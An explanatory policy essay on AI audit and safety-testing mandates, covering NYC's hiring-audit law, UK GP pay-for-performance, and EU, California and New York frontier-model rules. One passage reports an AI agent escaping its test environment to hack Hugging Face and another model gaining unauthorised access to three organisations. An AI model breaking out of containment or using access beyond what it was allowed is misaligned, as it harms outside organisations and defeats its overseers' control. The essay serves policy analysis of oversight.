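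The law requires the auditor to calculate each group's impact ratio, as in the four-fifths rule, for sex, race and combinations of the two. It doesn't set a minimum ratio, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers have no duty under the law to act on a disparity. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process.

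For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Some of the missing documents may not be violations, since 124 of the employers had no open jobs in New York City and others may have sent their notices by email. But of the 267 employers advertising jobs there, the researchers could find published audits for only 14.

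Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules the others. Two employers could therefore use the same software but only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight each says it gives the output. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

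This means nobody can calculate how many employers broke the law. A missing audit could mean that the employer ignored the law or that it had nothing to audit, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". The city could reduce the problem by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short statement of which hiring software it uses and why the law does or doesn't cover it. Failing to file one would then be a clear violation.

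Employers may also have a legal reason to keep an audit private. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. They also said many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Selective publication would produce this pattern, although the study can't prove that it did.

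*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of more than a year that found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. It also reports that missing information about applicants could often change an audit's result. Suppose an audit shows that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced, a comfortable ratio of 0.9. If another 60 applicants, all women, left the question about sex blank and 15 of them advanced, the true rate for women would be 60 of 160 and the ratio would be 0.75.

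### Who checked the employers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

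According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department took the 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits. The review therefore covered only employers that had at least partly complied, so an employer that published a flawed audit was more likely to attract attention than one that ignored the law and published nothing.

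The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better reviews of published audits, and partly accepted another. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate why it received so few. Waiting for complaints is a weak method because applicants often can't tell that software has rejected them. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

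There would probably be far fewer than 116 public audits without the law, but the audits can't show whether hiring has become fairer.

### Paying doctors to meet targets

British medicine has better evidence on what happens when an outside body starts and stops rewarding people for meeting targets. In April 2004 the National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which paid GP practices for their results on more than 150 indicators, such as the share of diabetic patients whose feet a clinician had examined. These payments initially made up 20% to 25% of practices' income.

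*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) compared performance with the levels projected from earlier trends. The table gives the median difference in percentage points.

| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payments introduced | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Payments withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |

The two rows mostly cover different indicators, so practices didn't necessarily lose more than they had gained. For 14 groups of similar indicators with data on both changes, the median gain was 1.4 points three years after payments began, and the median loss was 3.9 points three years after they ended. The gains may also be underestimates, because care was already improving before 2004 and some indicators were approaching 100%, so the earlier trend couldn't have continued for much longer.

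Part of the loss was in record-keeping. In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018) found that recorded lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points when England stopped paying for 12 indicators in 2014. Many doctors had probably stopped recording the advice, whether or not they still gave it. But thyroid tests for patients who needed them also fell, by 12.1 percentage points. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so some patients did get less care.

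Doing fewer checks doesn't always make care worse. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, quoted a doctors' representative who had expected some of the decline because practices had been paid to do certain checks every year, even though patients didn't need them that often.

Scotland ended the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept it, so the two could be compared directly. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) found that 10 of 16 indicators were significantly lower after three years than England's results would have predicted. Recorded care plans for people with serious mental illness, which a doctor could confirm by ticking a box, fell by 40.2 points. Flu vaccination did not differ significantly. Practices probably need less encouragement to continue work with a clear purpose and an established routine.

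Payment also distorted what doctors measured and did. Ho and colleagues cite research in which blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of year. After three years, care that earned no payment was slightly worse than expected, by a median of 1.9 points.

The same could happen with safety tests. A statement like "we tested for bias" in a model card resembles the tick box, and a log that the evaluation software writes during the test is closer to the laboratory result. A regulator would learn more from the log, although a company could still choose an easy test. The Scottish result also suggests that repealing a testing law could quickly undo its effect, at least where developers saw the test as paperwork.

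### Rules for the largest models

The rules for developers of large AI models mostly require a process. The table includes Local Law 144 for comparison.

| Rule | Main requirement | Does it name a tool or a result? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly outside audit of hiring software | A metric, but no result |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most capable models and reduce their risks | No particular test or score |
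| EU Code of Practice | Give regulators a safety framework that meets set criteria | Neither |
| California's SB-53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Neither, unless the company's framework does |
| New York State's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols and report serious incidents | Neither, unless the company's protocols do |
| US voluntary framework | Give the government early access to leading models | None made public |

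Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also try to make the model misbehave and document the results. A company could meet these requirements with a published benchmark such as StrongREJECT or, arguably, with its own test. In 2024, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues pointed out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that no agreed standards for such evaluations existed.

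The EU's AI Act requires developers of all general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers must follow an official template for the summary, which makes this one of the few cases in which a law requires them to use a particular documentation tool.

Developers can show that they meet the EU AI Act's safety duties by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California's law also relies on such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it isn't clear what would count as a violation. Both approaches let a company choose tests that suit its models. But the median framework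 in that study scored only 18%, so a company could follow its framework exactly and still do little to manage these risks.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to California's law for large developers. A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details, so outsiders can't tell which tests the government runs or which results would concern it.

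The word "voluntary" may also be misleading. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described in October how the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company that has seen this has a strong reason to cooperate, but without published criteria it can't know which safety tool would help.

### The first use of the EU's powers

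The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Paskov and colleagues list its main powers as demanding information, evaluating models directly or through independent experts, requiring safety measures, removing a model from the market and imposing fines. The largest fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales, a far greater threat to a large developer than New York City's $1,500 a day.

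The first cases concern an OpenAI agent that escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both incidents happened in the summer. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and then sent formal requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

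The European Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

As in New York City, the dispute is partly about whether the law applies at all. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the EU can require a company to test its models but has much less power to make it test them safely.

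### Outside assessors inside the companies

An inspector who sees only published reports can't easily distinguish a full test from a token one, but somebody who works inside the company might. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

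OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Outside assessments could reveal some private use of safety tools that is missing from the public record. An assessor with access to a company's logs could check how often and how fully it ran a benchmark, without relying on the company's account. But an assessor whose agreed scope covers only one kind of risk may never look at those logs. If the findings are delayed, customers may choose a model before they see them.

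Neither company describes its arrangement as a legal duty, so either could presumably narrow or end it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had warned in January that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. They proposed four levels of assurance and considered the top two not yet feasible. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out serious deception at the highest.

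Brundage and colleagues also recommended disclosing auditors' financial relationships, stopping companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and creating a body to supervise auditors. Their employers include METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to benefit from more outside assessment but also know its practical problems well.

### The case for mandates

A company that delays a launch for a safety test may lose customers to a competitor. Reminders and training can't fix this, but a mandate can largely remove the disadvantage by making every company run the test. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run evaluations only when they help the business or regulation requires them.

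An ongoing requirement to report results can also keep a test in use after the person who promoted it leaves. If the requirement specifies the questions, scoring rule and settings, customers can compare the results. Voluntary reporting has not produced comparable results so far, as the mostly empty table of safety benchmarks shows.

Requirements can produce empty paperwork. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect use of the surgical checklist, with little measurable benefit. But this is mainly an argument for better inspection. New York City could have found many more problems by reading the published audits more carefully, without changing Local Law 144.

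A weak test is harder to correct once it is written into law. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could do harm because models change quickly and benchmark questions can leak into training data. A law written in 2024 might well have required TruthfulQA, then the most commonly reported open safety dataset, even though its scores closely tracked models' general ability. Companies would then have had to keep reporting TruthfulQA scores while researchers moved on to better tests.

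A required test may also measure the wrong version of a model. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, which Meta tested for harmful answers with its safeguards in place. People who download the model can cheaply remove those safeguards by training it further, so the results are weak evidence of what a malicious user could do with it. A company could likewise pass a required benchmark by testing a model with its safeguards in place.

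Paskov and colleagues propose a panel of independent researchers to keep the EU's standards up to date. A law could refer to the panel's current list of tests, so that replacing a bad test wouldn't require new legislation. The panel would need protection from industry pressure. Frequent changes would make scores harder to compare over time, but keeping each test for at least a year and running the old and new versions together once would help.

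For now, it seems safer to require companies to disclose which tests they ran, on which versions and with what settings, than to require a particular score. Few safety tools have good evidence that they work, so a required score could easily create false assurance. Disclosure rules would have to cover unfavourable results and protect companies that report them in good faith. Otherwise, they would encourage the selective publication that Local Law 144 may have produced.

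### Small firms

A required test can take nearly as much work at a small firm as at a large one. Suppose an audit of hiring software costs $50,000. An employer that hires 20,000 people a year pays $2.50 per hire, while one that hires 20 pays $2,500. The small employer may stop using the software. If the software is biased, that is a good result unless the employer's managers are more biased.

The EU's heaviest duties avoid much of this problem by covering only the most capable models, and California's and New York State's laws apply to large developers. Local Law 144 covers employers of any size. It lets employers that use the same vendor's software share the work of an audit by combining their data, but the combined result may provide little information about any one employer.

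It would make more sense for the vendor to commission one thorough audit, because the vendor has the code and training data, which the employer and its auditor usually can't see. The city put the duty on employers because it has no power over software companies based elsewhere. A state or national government could make the vendor responsible for the audit and leave employers to check only how the software works with their own applicants.
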